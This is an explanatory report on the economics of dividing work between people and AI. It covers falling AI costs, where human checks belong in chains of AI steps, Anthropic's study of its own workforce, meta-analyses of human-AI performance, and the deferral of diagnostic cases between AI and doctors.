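In the example, a fall in the price of AI has the same effect as sharing. If all three systems cost a tenth as much, a single firm would face the same choice as ten firms that share them at today's prices. The 100% system becomes the cheapest for a single firm once prices fall to about a seventeenth of today's level.

Li and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 22% more computing each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts this growth at 49% a year for AI chips since 2023. Better software has lowered costs further. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark scores with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell five- to tenfold a year among models that offered the best performance for their price. Thompson also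 co-authored this paper.

Epoch AI arrives at roughly the same range and gives an example. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (pieces of text the model produces) to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total price fell about threefold in eight months. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach each level of performance and estimate a faster fall, about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

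*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Zhu adjusted the list prices of several hundred models for capability and estimated that the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Other reasonable measures of capability give estimates from 29% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months, when new models entered the market, and prices did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not tell whether the price of a completed task had fallen, because the data on how many tokens each model uses were collected only once, in the summer of 2026.

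| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Time until the 100% system is cheapest for one firm in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 40% | 5.5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 1.2 to 1.7 years |
| Emberson and Roodman | 13-fold | 1.1 years |

The estimates differ partly because Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while the others follow the cheapest model that reaches a given level. A firm that needs a particular standard can switch to the cheapest model that meets it, so the faster estimates are probably closer to what it would experience. They may still overstate the pace for real work because, as Epoch AI notes, small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

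The last column also assumes that the whole price of a system falls as fast as the price of using a model, but engineers' pay does not. If half the price of each system in the example were pay that stayed constant, a firm on its own would never get past the 80% system, because the 95% one would always cost at least $12,500 more and save only $9,000 more. Cheaper computing alone would not bring about full automation. The firm would also have to share the cost of engineering with other firms, most simply by buying a finished service.

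Prices also fall only for levels of performance that some model has already reached. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose three- to 18-fold a year, because developers got part of the improvement from larger models and longer reasoning. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on reasoning puzzles. A task that last year's best model could do may now be cheap to automate fully, while one that needs today's best model may be cheaper to split with a person.

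For some work, no model is good enough yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models, among them Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

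## When do human checks cost more than they save?

Checking an AI's work takes a person's time, which Li and colleagues' cost equation leaves out. Demirer and colleagues build their model around it. In the model, a firm makes its product in a fixed sequence of steps and chooses how to do each one:

- Manual: a person does the step without AI.
- Augmented: the AI does the step, and a person prompts it, reviews the output and approves it.
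- Automated: the AI does the step and passes its output straight to another AI step, and nobody looks at it in between.

In an AI chain, AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the last. The data scientist's three AI steps (data, analysis and draft report) are an example.

### What each extra step costs

If the output fails the check, the AI tries the whole chain again. An attempt succeeds only if every step does. Demirer and colleagues assume that steps fail independently, so the chances of success multiply, as the qualities do in O-ring production. On average, the person spends

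t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

on the chain, where t is the time needed to prompt the AI and check the result once, and each q is the AI's chance of getting one step right. The AI's own working time costs nothing in this model.

This report's own example applies the formula to the data scientist's three AI steps. A prompt and its check together take 10 minutes, and the data scientist catches every failure and has the AI try again. If the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets all three right in 73% of attempts, so using one final check takes 13.7 minutes on average, including retries. Checking each step separately takes 11.1 minutes per step, or 33.3 in all. If the AI gets each step right only 50% of the time, it gets all three right in one attempt out of eight. Using one final check then takes 80 minutes on average, while checking each step takes 60.

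| AI's success rate per step | One final check | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.0 min | 60.0 min | 60.0 min |
| 58% | 51.3 min | 47.0 min | 51.7 min |
| 70% | 29.2 min | 34.7 min | 42.9 min |
| 90% | 13.7 min | 23.5 min | 33.3 min |
| 99% | 10.3 min | 20.3 min | 30.3 min |

At a success rate of about 58%, one check and three checks take equally long, but two checks are quicker. Between 50% and 62%, the data scientist finishes soonest by checking the analysis and then the draft. Longer workflows offer more options between checking once and checking every step. With ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time, checking only at the end takes 93 minutes and checking every step takes 125, while checking halfway and at the end takes 61.

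When each AI step succeeds 90% of the time, a single step takes 11.1 minutes of the data scientist's time, a chain of two takes 12.3 and a chain of three takes 13.7. The second and third steps add little more than a minute each because the data scientist reads only one report per attempt, however many steps came before it. Demirer and colleagues therefore describe checking as a fixed cost of the chain. A longer chain takes more of the data scientist's time only because each attempt is more likely to fail.

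This can reverse the usual rule of giving each step to whoever can do it faster. Suppose the data scientist can build the analysis by hand in 8 minutes, while having the AI build it and checking the result takes 11.1. Working by hand is faster for that step alone, but it breaks the chain because the AI does the steps before and after. The data then need their own check, and the total time rises from 13.7 minutes to 30.2. The chain would be quicker even if the data scientist could build the analysis instantly. If the analysis took 8 minutes by hand, the chain would be quicker even if the AI got that step right only half the time.

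Demirer and colleagues assume that the final check, reading the report, takes the same effort whether the AI or the data scientist found the data. Much depends on this assumption, but in practice a careful reader might want to trace the figures back to their source. If the AI gets each step right 90% of the time and each separate check takes 10 minutes, a single final check is still quicker as long as it takes less than about 24 minutes per attempt.

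### Checks that miss errors

A check that misses errors makes the work look faster, because the person accepts some bad results instead of asking for another attempt. The next table extends the same illustration at 90% per step. With three checks, each covers only its own step.

| Arrangement | Average time | Accepted results that contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| One final check that catches every failure | 13.7 min | 0% |
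| One final check that catches 80% | 12.8 min | 6.9% |
| One final check that catches 50% | 11.6 min | 15.7% |
| Three checks that each catch 80% | 32.6 min | 6.4% |

If every check catches 80% of failures, three checks let through almost as many errors as one. The two extra checks add 20 minutes per report and prevent about one bad report for every 185 checked. By Lijo's break-even measure, they save time overall only if an error takes more than 61 hours to fix later.

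Separate checks are much more useful if they catch errors that a final check can't. A report based on the wrong dataset may read well, but someone looking at the dataset might notice the problem at once. If the final check catches only half of the failures and the separate checks catch 80%, three checks prevent about nine bad reports in a hundred. In that case, they save more time than they take if an error takes more than about 3 hours 45 minutes to fix. A firm deciding where to put its checks should ask which errors remain visible in the finished product, as well as how often the AI fails.

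### Why a small improvement can change a whole workflow

So far, the checker's wage has been fixed. In what Demirer and colleagues call the long run, firms can also redraw jobs and hire people with different skills. A check can then take more time than it saves and still lower the cost. In one of their examples, a step takes 5 hours by hand and needs a worker paid 5 an hour (in arbitrary units), so it costs 25. An AI succeeds at the step only one time in eight, but a worker paid 1 an hour can manage each attempt in an hour. With the AI, the step takes 8 hours and costs 8 on average.

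Another of their examples has two steps. A specialist paid 5 an hour does the first in one hour and spends another hour handing over the result. A worker paid 2 an hour then does the second in four hours. The total cost is 18. The first step is much harder for the AI. If it has a chance α of completing an ordinary step, such as the second, its chance of completing the first is only α⁶. Managing one attempt at either step takes an hour.

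When α is below 0.25, the firm does better without AI. Between 0.25 and about 0.77, it uses AI for the second step and keeps the specialist, and the cost falls slowly as the AI improves. Above that, it is cheapest to put both steps into one chain, drop the specialist and have the lower-paid worker check the final output. Raising α from 0.67 to 0.77 saves the firm about 0.5, but raising it from 0.77 to 0.87 saves about 7.2.

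When the firm makes this switch, the AI still fails at the specialist's step about four times in five. The worker needs about six attempts to get one good result, which is cheaper only because the worker's time costs so much less than the specialist's. Demirer and colleagues suggest that such thresholds help explain why a new technology's productivity gains can be small for years and then grow quickly.

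The example assumes that someone without the specialist's training can tell whether the specialist's step went right, because in the model the checker needs only enough skill to manage the last step. That is plausible for a computer program that either runs or crashes, but much less so for a contract. If the checker had to be a specialist paid 5 an hour, the firm would not switch until α reached about 0.88.

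### Scattered steps and the evidence for chains

One human check can cover a chain of AI steps only if those steps are next to each other. Demirer and colleagues compare two jobs with the same number of steps, half of them easy for AI and half nearly impossible. Each step takes 5 minutes by hand, while prompting the AI and checking its output takes 1 minute. With ten steps, the job takes 50 minutes without AI. If the easy and hard steps alternate, each easy step needs its own check and the job takes 30 minutes. If the five easy steps come first, one check covers them all and the job takes 26 minutes. Grouping the easy steps saves 4 minutes, but the hard steps still take 25 of the remaining 26.

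They expect the same contrast between lecturing and tutoring. A lecturer can hand over the background research, slides and examples to an AI as one block. A tutor does similar work in small pieces between exchanges with a student, so fewer steps can be chained together. An AI good enough to do all of the tutoring would remove this obstacle, and they expect AI to enter tutoring in that form.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues treated each of roughly 18,000 tasks in the O*NET database as a step. They used human ratings to identify which tasks AI could do in half the time or less, and records of millions of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to identify which tasks people had used it for. O*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks, so the researchers had another AI model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks into a likely sequence. The data cover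 872 occupations, and people had used Claude for at least one task in 64% of them.

The results were consistent with three predictions:

- Tasks that people did with AI tended to come in runs. The researchers compared the sequences with versions in which they had shuffled each occupation's tasks at random.
- Among occupations with the same share of AI-suitable tasks, those whose suitable tasks were more scattered used AI for a substantially smaller share of their work.
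- When similar tasks appeared in different occupations, people were more likely to use AI for the task where they also used it for the neighbouring ones.

The second result adds to the case against counting exposed tasks. The third best tests the idea of chains, because it compares similar tasks in different surroundings. This helps rule out the possibility that runs of AI use arise simply because neighbouring tasks resemble each other, as two writing tasks do.

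The order of the tasks is the weakest part of the data. Ten differently worded prompts gave sequences that agreed on the order of about four in five pairs of tasks, and the main results held up across them, but some occupations may have no natural sequence. The researchers also counted 1,017 tasks as manual even though people had used Claude for them, because Anthropic had withheld the details for privacy or could not classify the conversations. They expect that this made the patterns look weaker than they are.

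A bigger limitation is that the tests do not distinguish automated steps from augmented ones. They show that people use AI for neighbouring tasks, which fits the model, but they do not show that people stop checking between those tasks. Demirer and colleagues do not claim the relationships are causal.

### Human attention at Anthropic

When a firm's staff has little time for checking, each check costs the firm more than the checker's wage because it also reduces how much work they can approve. In the three-step illustration, a data scientist with 40 hours a week for checking can approve 72 reports with three checks each, or 175 with one. If the AI can produce far more than 175 reports a week, checking time limits how many the firm can complete.

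*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues), which Anthropic published about its own workforce in October 2026, describes a company in roughly this position. The researchers used employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, surveys, hiring scorecards and 17 interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻.

By August 2026, AI agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research department the ratio was 19 to one, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the researchers excluded waits of more than 30 minutes from the agents' time and assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. Some shorter waits may therefore count as agent hours, and the ratio would be lower if employees worked longer weeks. An agent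 hour may also produce less than a human hour, so the ratio does not mean that agents did six sevenths of the work.

The study also estimates how long an employee would need to read everything that their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
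|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The engineers' figure amounts to more than six million words. Someone who spent the whole week reading would get through about 9% of it. Nobody needs to read it all, since much of what an agent writes is probably useless once the task is finished. But engineers can't be checking most of the intermediate steps, so they must be relying on something like AI chains. In marketing, a person could still read everything, but it would take nearly a third of the week.

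Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that Claude sessions spent 80% of their elapsed time waiting for a person's input. Adding more agents would do little to reduce the waiting, because they would need input from the same people. The waiting may not matter, though. An idle agent costs much less than an idle engineer, and Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

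The agents are poor at showing which requests are urgent. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as anxiously as with a cut finger. Employees have responded by building tools to ration their attention. Hochstein's examples include an agent that sorts other agents' requests, performance reviews for agents, and agents that review each other's output. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that "meta-work", the study's term for this management of agents, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions.

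An agent that reviews another agent's output can replace some human checks, which lets one person manage a longer chain, but it doesn't help with errors that both agents miss. Maintaining such tools also takes human attention. A tool that saves half an hour of checking but takes an hour to maintain makes the bottleneck worse.

Output rose despite the waiting. Engineers submitted changes to the company's code about five times as often as they had six months earlier. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* also compares 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code afterwards, and the company deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's. This is some evidence that reduced checking had not let in a lot of bad code, although this measure would miss errors that nobody had yet found. Wilmers and colleagues caution that engineers did not adopt the tools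 at random, and that more code does not necessarily mean better code or more benefit to the business.

### Fewer junior hires

If attention and judgement are scarce, a firm has less reason to hire people mainly to carry out well-defined steps. Junior people fell from 27% of Anthropic's new technical staff in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all its technical staff. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. According to Wilmers and colleagues, hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement, and put less weight on technical expertise.

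These are shares of a company that tripled in size in a year, and its technical hiring kept growing in absolute terms, so the number of junior technical staff probably rose even as the company came to rely on them less. Hochstein worries about the whole industry doing the same, because firms that stop hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays other doubts about the study from outside researchers, as reported by the *Guardian*. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said that the study was written from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares, and that no outside auditor had assessed it. Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market within weeks. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute found it strange to describe human attention as a bottleneck, and called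 it shortsighted to hire fewer beginners while giving some of the software work to AI.

Posada's objection applies most strongly to the figures on agent hours and output, which help Anthropic sell its product. The company had less to gain from reporting that agents spend most of a session waiting, or that their output would take weeks to read, but nobody outside Anthropic can check those figures against the underlying records.

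There is also no similar company without AI to compare the hiring figures with. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University, speaking about the wider labour market, said that conditions in AI-exposed jobs had worsened before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Frank pointed to cuts after the pandemic hiring boom and to employers who blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Neither explanation fits Anthropic well, since it was growing fast, but a growing company may also choose experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI.

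After studying its own staff, Anthropic published *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews about 58 companies' use of Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Demirer and colleagues' model would predict this benefit from reorganising, since its largest savings come when a firm redraws jobs. But all 58 companies were already using Claude, so the interviews can't show how often firms try such a reorganisation and find it isn't worth the trouble.

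## Do people working with AI do better than AI alone?

On average, people working with AI do not do better than AI alone, although they do better than people without AI. But most of the experiments behind this answer used the AI as an adviser, and few tested having the AI do some steps of a task and a person do the others.

### How researchers average different experiments

One experiment might count correct diagnoses while another grades essays out of ten, so researchers convert each result into a standardised effect size before combining them in a meta-analysis. The effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. If people working alone average 60 on a test, people with AI average 65, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.5. The meta-analyses below use a version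 called Hedges' g, which corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the effect size.

If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 means that the average person with AI would outscore about 69% of people without it, not that people do 50% better with AI. The same five-point gain would give an effect size of 0.25 if the standard deviation were 20, so the effect size depends on how alike the participants are as well as on how much the AI helps them.

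### From older AI to generative AI

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images. It included only experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published a second synthesis, of experiments with generative AI. It included experiments even if they had not tested the AI alone.

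| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes in total | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Effect sizes that include AI alone | 370 | 171 |

On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 2026 figures would mean that people with AI score 5.3 points higher than people alone, but 3.5 points lower than people alone or AI alone, whichever does better. The two syntheses share almost no studies, which makes the repeated pattern more convincing. The shortfall looks larger for generative AI, but the margins of error overlap widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

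Adding 0.53 and 0.35 does not show that generative AI beats people by 0.88, because the two figures come from different sets of experiments. The first draws on 451 experiments and the second on only 54, and researchers who test the AI alone may choose different tasks from those who do not.

Comparing the combination with the better of the two is also slightly unfair to the combination. If a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will usually score a little higher in an experiment by luck, and the combination then has to beat that lucky score. This effect is small in large experiments and probably can't explain a gap of 0.35. Unusual results matter more, because when Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, the gap shrank to 0.20, but was still clearly there.

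The estimated gain over people working alone may also be somewhat too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen if researchers tend to publish small studies only when the results are impressive. Vaccaro and colleagues also pooled gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, which may be worth very different amounts to an employer. The results do not show how working with AI affects learning, skills or a company's performance over the longer term.

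AI agents did most of the work of the 2026 synthesis, screening 15,495 records, reading the promising papers and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had an agent built on another company's model check 30 more. That agent agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten. But the main finding is similar to the 2024 result, which is some reassurance that such errors did not produce it.

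The averages are a poor guide to any particular task. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Some combinations of people and AI did better than either alone, and others did far worse than the average.

### How a person can lower the AI's score

When a person and an AI answer the same question, someone has to decide whose answer to use. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution. The result then depends on how well the person can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

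Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A person then reviews every answer, correcting 6 of the 20 wrong ones but also replacing 12 of the 80 right ones with wrong answers. The final score is 74, six points below the AI's own. If the person would have scored 60 without help, this is augmentation without synergy, because the AI raised the person's score by 14 points but would have scored higher alone.

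This person is not bad at spotting errors. They corrected 30% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 15% of the right ones, so their changes were more than random. They still lowered the score because there were four times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to correct. In general,

final accuracy = p + c × (1 − p) − s × p,

where p is the AI's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The person improves on the AI only if c ÷ s is greater than p ÷ (1 − p).

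| AI's accuracy | How many times likelier the person must be to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

A reviewer who improves a mediocre AI's work can make a good AI's work worse, even when just as careful. Reviewers can still improve a good AI's work if they have information that the AI lacks. For example, a lawyer who has heard that a supplier is about to go bankrupt has good reason to change a payment clause, however well the AI drafts in general. A reviewer who only has a vague feeling that an answer looks wrong is much less likely to improve it.

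In the hotel-review experiment, people with AI scored four points below the AI alone, so for every 100 reviews they must have replaced at least four of its right answers with wrong ones. In the bird-image experiment, people with AI scored 17 points above the AI alone, so for every 100 images they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues mention that people sometimes rely on AI too much and sometimes too little. When the AI is better at the task than the person, the two together can score below the AI alone only if the person relies on it too little, because a person who accepted all of its answers would match its score. When the person is better, the harm comes from accepting bad advice. Telling people to be more sceptical of AI may therefore help when the person is better at the task but hurt when the AI is.

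### Which combinations do better

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features of the experiments that were associated with better or worse results. The numbers in the table are effect sizes.

| Feature of the experiment | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI stronger alone | Synergy −0.54 | Large augmentation |
| Person stronger alone | Synergy +0.46 | No large augmentation |
| Choosing between set options | Synergy −0.27 | AI alone well ahead of people |
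| Creating something open-ended | Synergy +0.19, possibly chance | AI and people about equal |
| Person and AI do different parts | Synergy +0.22, possibly chance | More augmentation and more synergy |
| AI explains its answers | No significant effect | More augmentation |

In the 2024 data, the strongest predictor of synergy was whether the person or the AI did better alone. When the person was stronger, the two together outperformed either alone, but when the AI was stronger, they did worse than the AI alone. If people had followed the AI on a random selection of questions, their scores would have fallen between their solo scores and the AI's, with no synergy. The pattern fits the idea that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

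The newer results support this encouraging pattern less. When people are stronger than the AI, augmentation and synergy are the same thing, because both compare the combination with people alone. With generative AI, the combination beat people alone by a wide margin only where the AI was stronger. A company therefore can't assume that its experts will gain much from a generative AI weaker than they are. Where the AI is stronger, the combination may do much better than people alone but still worse than the AI alone.

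The evidence for a difference between decisions and creative work is thinner. About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose between set options, and only 34 came from creative tasks. The average effect for creative tasks was positive but not significantly different from zero, though it was significantly better than the average for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Writing a document usually takes some insight, which a person may supply, and much routine text, which an AI can produce as well as a person or better. Creative work may therefore be easier to divide than a decision, for which the person and the AI each tend to make the whole choice.

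Division of labour is also the feature closest to partial automation. As of 2024, only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to show anything. By October 2026 there were enough, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that some division of labour was associated with more augmentation and more synergy. This would make sense if the problem with combining people and AI is that both answer the same question. A lawyer who negotiates while an AI searches old contracts does not have to choose between her own answer and the AI's, at least until she relies on the search.

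All of these patterns are associations. Researchers may have divided the labour mainly in tasks that split neatly, or designed the division more carefully than a simple advice screen, and either could have produced better results. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each feature separately, so they could not separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. They also tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests. If division of labour had no link to synergy, chance would produce a result this strong about 3% of the time. If they tested ten features unrelated to synergy or to each other, at least one would look this strong about 27% of the time.

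The finding on explanations needs the same caution, especially as the 2024 analysis found no effect. The finding concerns augmentation, and an explanation could raise people's scores just by persuading them to accept the AI's answer more often. That helps when the AI is usually right, but it would not raise their scores above the AI's own.

### An experiment in which people and AI together beat both

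*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person worked alone first, then in conversation with either OpenAI's GPT-4o or a much weaker AI model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also had scores for each model alone on the same set of 396 questions.

| | Correct answers alone | Estimated gain for people who used it |
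|---|---|---|
| People | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 24 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 16 points |

People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and people with Llama did better than people alone, so both combinations achieved synergy. The two models scored 32 points apart on their own, but only about six points apart when people worked with them. A company that chose an AI only by its test score could therefore overestimate how much the better model would add to its staff's work.

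People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so the gain did not come only from adopting its answers. On questions that both the person and the AI would probably have gotten wrong alone, the pair scored 4.6 points higher than if they had always used the answer of whichever was likelier to be right. Everyone worked alone first, so practice could have helped, but Riedl and Weidmann checked data from another group and found that the order made little difference.

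They then applied the same methods to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people judged the sentiment of texts or solved logic problems. The AI gave them a recommendation and an explanation, but they could not ask it anything. On average, they too did better than either people or AI alone. But on every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Nearly all the gain came from accepting the AI's right answers, and people achieved only 21% to 38% of what they would have gained by picking the right answer whenever they or the AI had it.

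The average depends on how often the AI is right on the questions chosen. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, the advantage of people working with AI over both people alone and AI alone held up for judging sentiment but not for the logic problems. A set of logic problems with more questions that the AI gets wrong could have changed which did best.

Riedl and Weidmann attribute the contrast between the two experiments to conversation, which lets people probe an answer and work towards a new one. They may be right, but the experiments also differed in their questions, participants and AI systems. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers would need to give everyone the same questions and the same AI, and randomly assign people either to talk with it or just to receive its advice.

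Some people were also better at working with AI than others, and they were not always the ones who did best alone. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. It rose to 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone, which let the researchers measure their ability more precisely. People who did better with AI tended to write messages that took account of what information the AI already had and what it still needed, but this habit did not clearly predict how well they did alone. The researchers did not assign people to write this way, so the habit may just reflect some other skill. Still, an employer would learn more by testing staff with the tool than by assuming that the best unaided workers will use it best.

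Both AI models date from 2024, and GPT-4o answered only 71% of the questions correctly, which left people many errors to correct. To match the AI's own score at that accuracy, someone reviewing its answers has to be about 2.4 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. For an AI that scored 97%, the figure would be 32. Current models would probably answer far more of these questions correctly, so the result does not show that people would improve on them. More accurate AI would not remove every problem, because when people working with GPT-4o got a question wrong that they would have got right alone, the AI had usually given them correct advice.

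### AI against doctors

The gap between AI and people is now much wider in medical diagnosis. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Earlier medical AI mostly received all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO instead simulates a panel of clinical experts, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). It chooses what to ask about the patient's history, uses the answers to select tests, and revises its possible diagnoses as results come in.

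Researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%.

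The study compared MAI-DxO alone with individual doctors and did not test doctors working with it, so it cannot show whether a doctor would improve or worsen the system's results. It does show a lot of room for augmentation, since a doctor who accepted all of the system's diagnoses on the complex cases would go from 36% to 83% correct. To do better than 83%, the doctor would have to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to change a right one to a wrong one. That seems hard for someone who solves roughly a third of such cases alone, but the doctor might do it by noticing a few specific things that the system tends to miss.

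The doctors in the comparison were generalists, and the complex cases were highly unusual. In practice, a generalist might send such a patient to a specialist, and the study included no teams of specialists. The gap on the emergency cases is therefore more informative about ordinary work. The AI led by 33 points on those cases, still more than twice GPT-4o's lead over people in Riedl and Weidmann's data.

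These were also simulations, and they did not measure treatment or patient outcomes. The simulation could supply the findings and test results that MAI-DxO requested, but in a hospital someone has to examine the patient and carry out the tests. Letting AI make the whole diagnosis would therefore fully automate that task but only partly automate the patient's care. This is a division by step, and the experiments in which a doctor gives a second opinion on the AI's diagnosis would provide little evidence about how well it works.

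Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO. According to EconoTimes, researchers will compare the system's assessments with those that doctors make independently. That would test the AI on real patients, but to find out whether doctors using it do better than it does alone, the study would also need a group of doctors who see its assessment before making their own.

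## How should cases be divided between people and AI?

A doctor who sees an AI's diagnosis before making her own still decides every case. A hospital could instead let the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and send the others to the doctor, an arrangement researchers call deferral. Deferral avoids having the doctor and the AI answer the same question, and some division of labour was associated with better results in the experiments with generative AI.

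### How deferral can beat both the doctor and the AI

Dividing cases helps when the AI is more accurate than a person on some of them and less accurate on others. In this report's own example, an AI is confident on 700 of 1,000 scans and gets 98% of those right. It is unsure on the other 300 and gets 70% right. A doctor gets 90% right in both groups.

| Who decides | Right on the 700 confident scans | Right on the 300 unsure scans | Total right | Scans the doctor reads |
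|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 686 | 210 | 896 | 0 |
| Doctor alone | 630 | 270 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Deferral | 686 | 270 | 956 | 300 |

The doctor and the AI are almost equally accurate overall, but deferring the AI's low-confidence scans to the doctor cuts the errors from about 100 to 44, and she reads only 30% of the scans. Even if those scans take her twice as long to read as the others, she saves more than half of her time.

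The doctor could also review the AI's answer on every scan. Where the AI is confident, she would improve the result only if she were more than 49 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Where it is unsure, 2.3 times would be enough. Deferral therefore keeps her from reviewing the scans where her changes are most likely to do harm.

The gain disappears if the doctor and the AI find the same scans hard. Suppose blurred images are hard for both, and she also reads only 70% of the 300 unsure scans correctly. Deferral then produces 896 correct readings, the same as the AI alone. If she still got 900 right when reading every scan herself, she would do slightly better without the AI.

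Each additional percentage point of the doctor's accuracy on the scans that the AI is unsure about adds three correct answers. A hospital considering deferral therefore needs to measure its doctors' accuracy on those scans in particular, because their average accuracy on all scans could be the same in both versions of the example.

### Why seeing the AI's predictions did not help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, first reported in 2023, that tested what happens when people see the AI's answer and decide every case. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both.

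The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays. It estimated the probability that each condition was present without using the clinical history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' own probabilities 18% closer to the AI's, but on average their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they took 4% longer. Having the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

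The predictions had no average effect because the gains in some cases cancelled out the losses in others. They helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes.

One mistake was that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the model that fitted their behaviour best, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own judgement 0.88, where an ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1. This mistake wastes information, but it can't by itself make a decision worse, because the radiologist still adjusts their judgement in the right direction, but not far enough.

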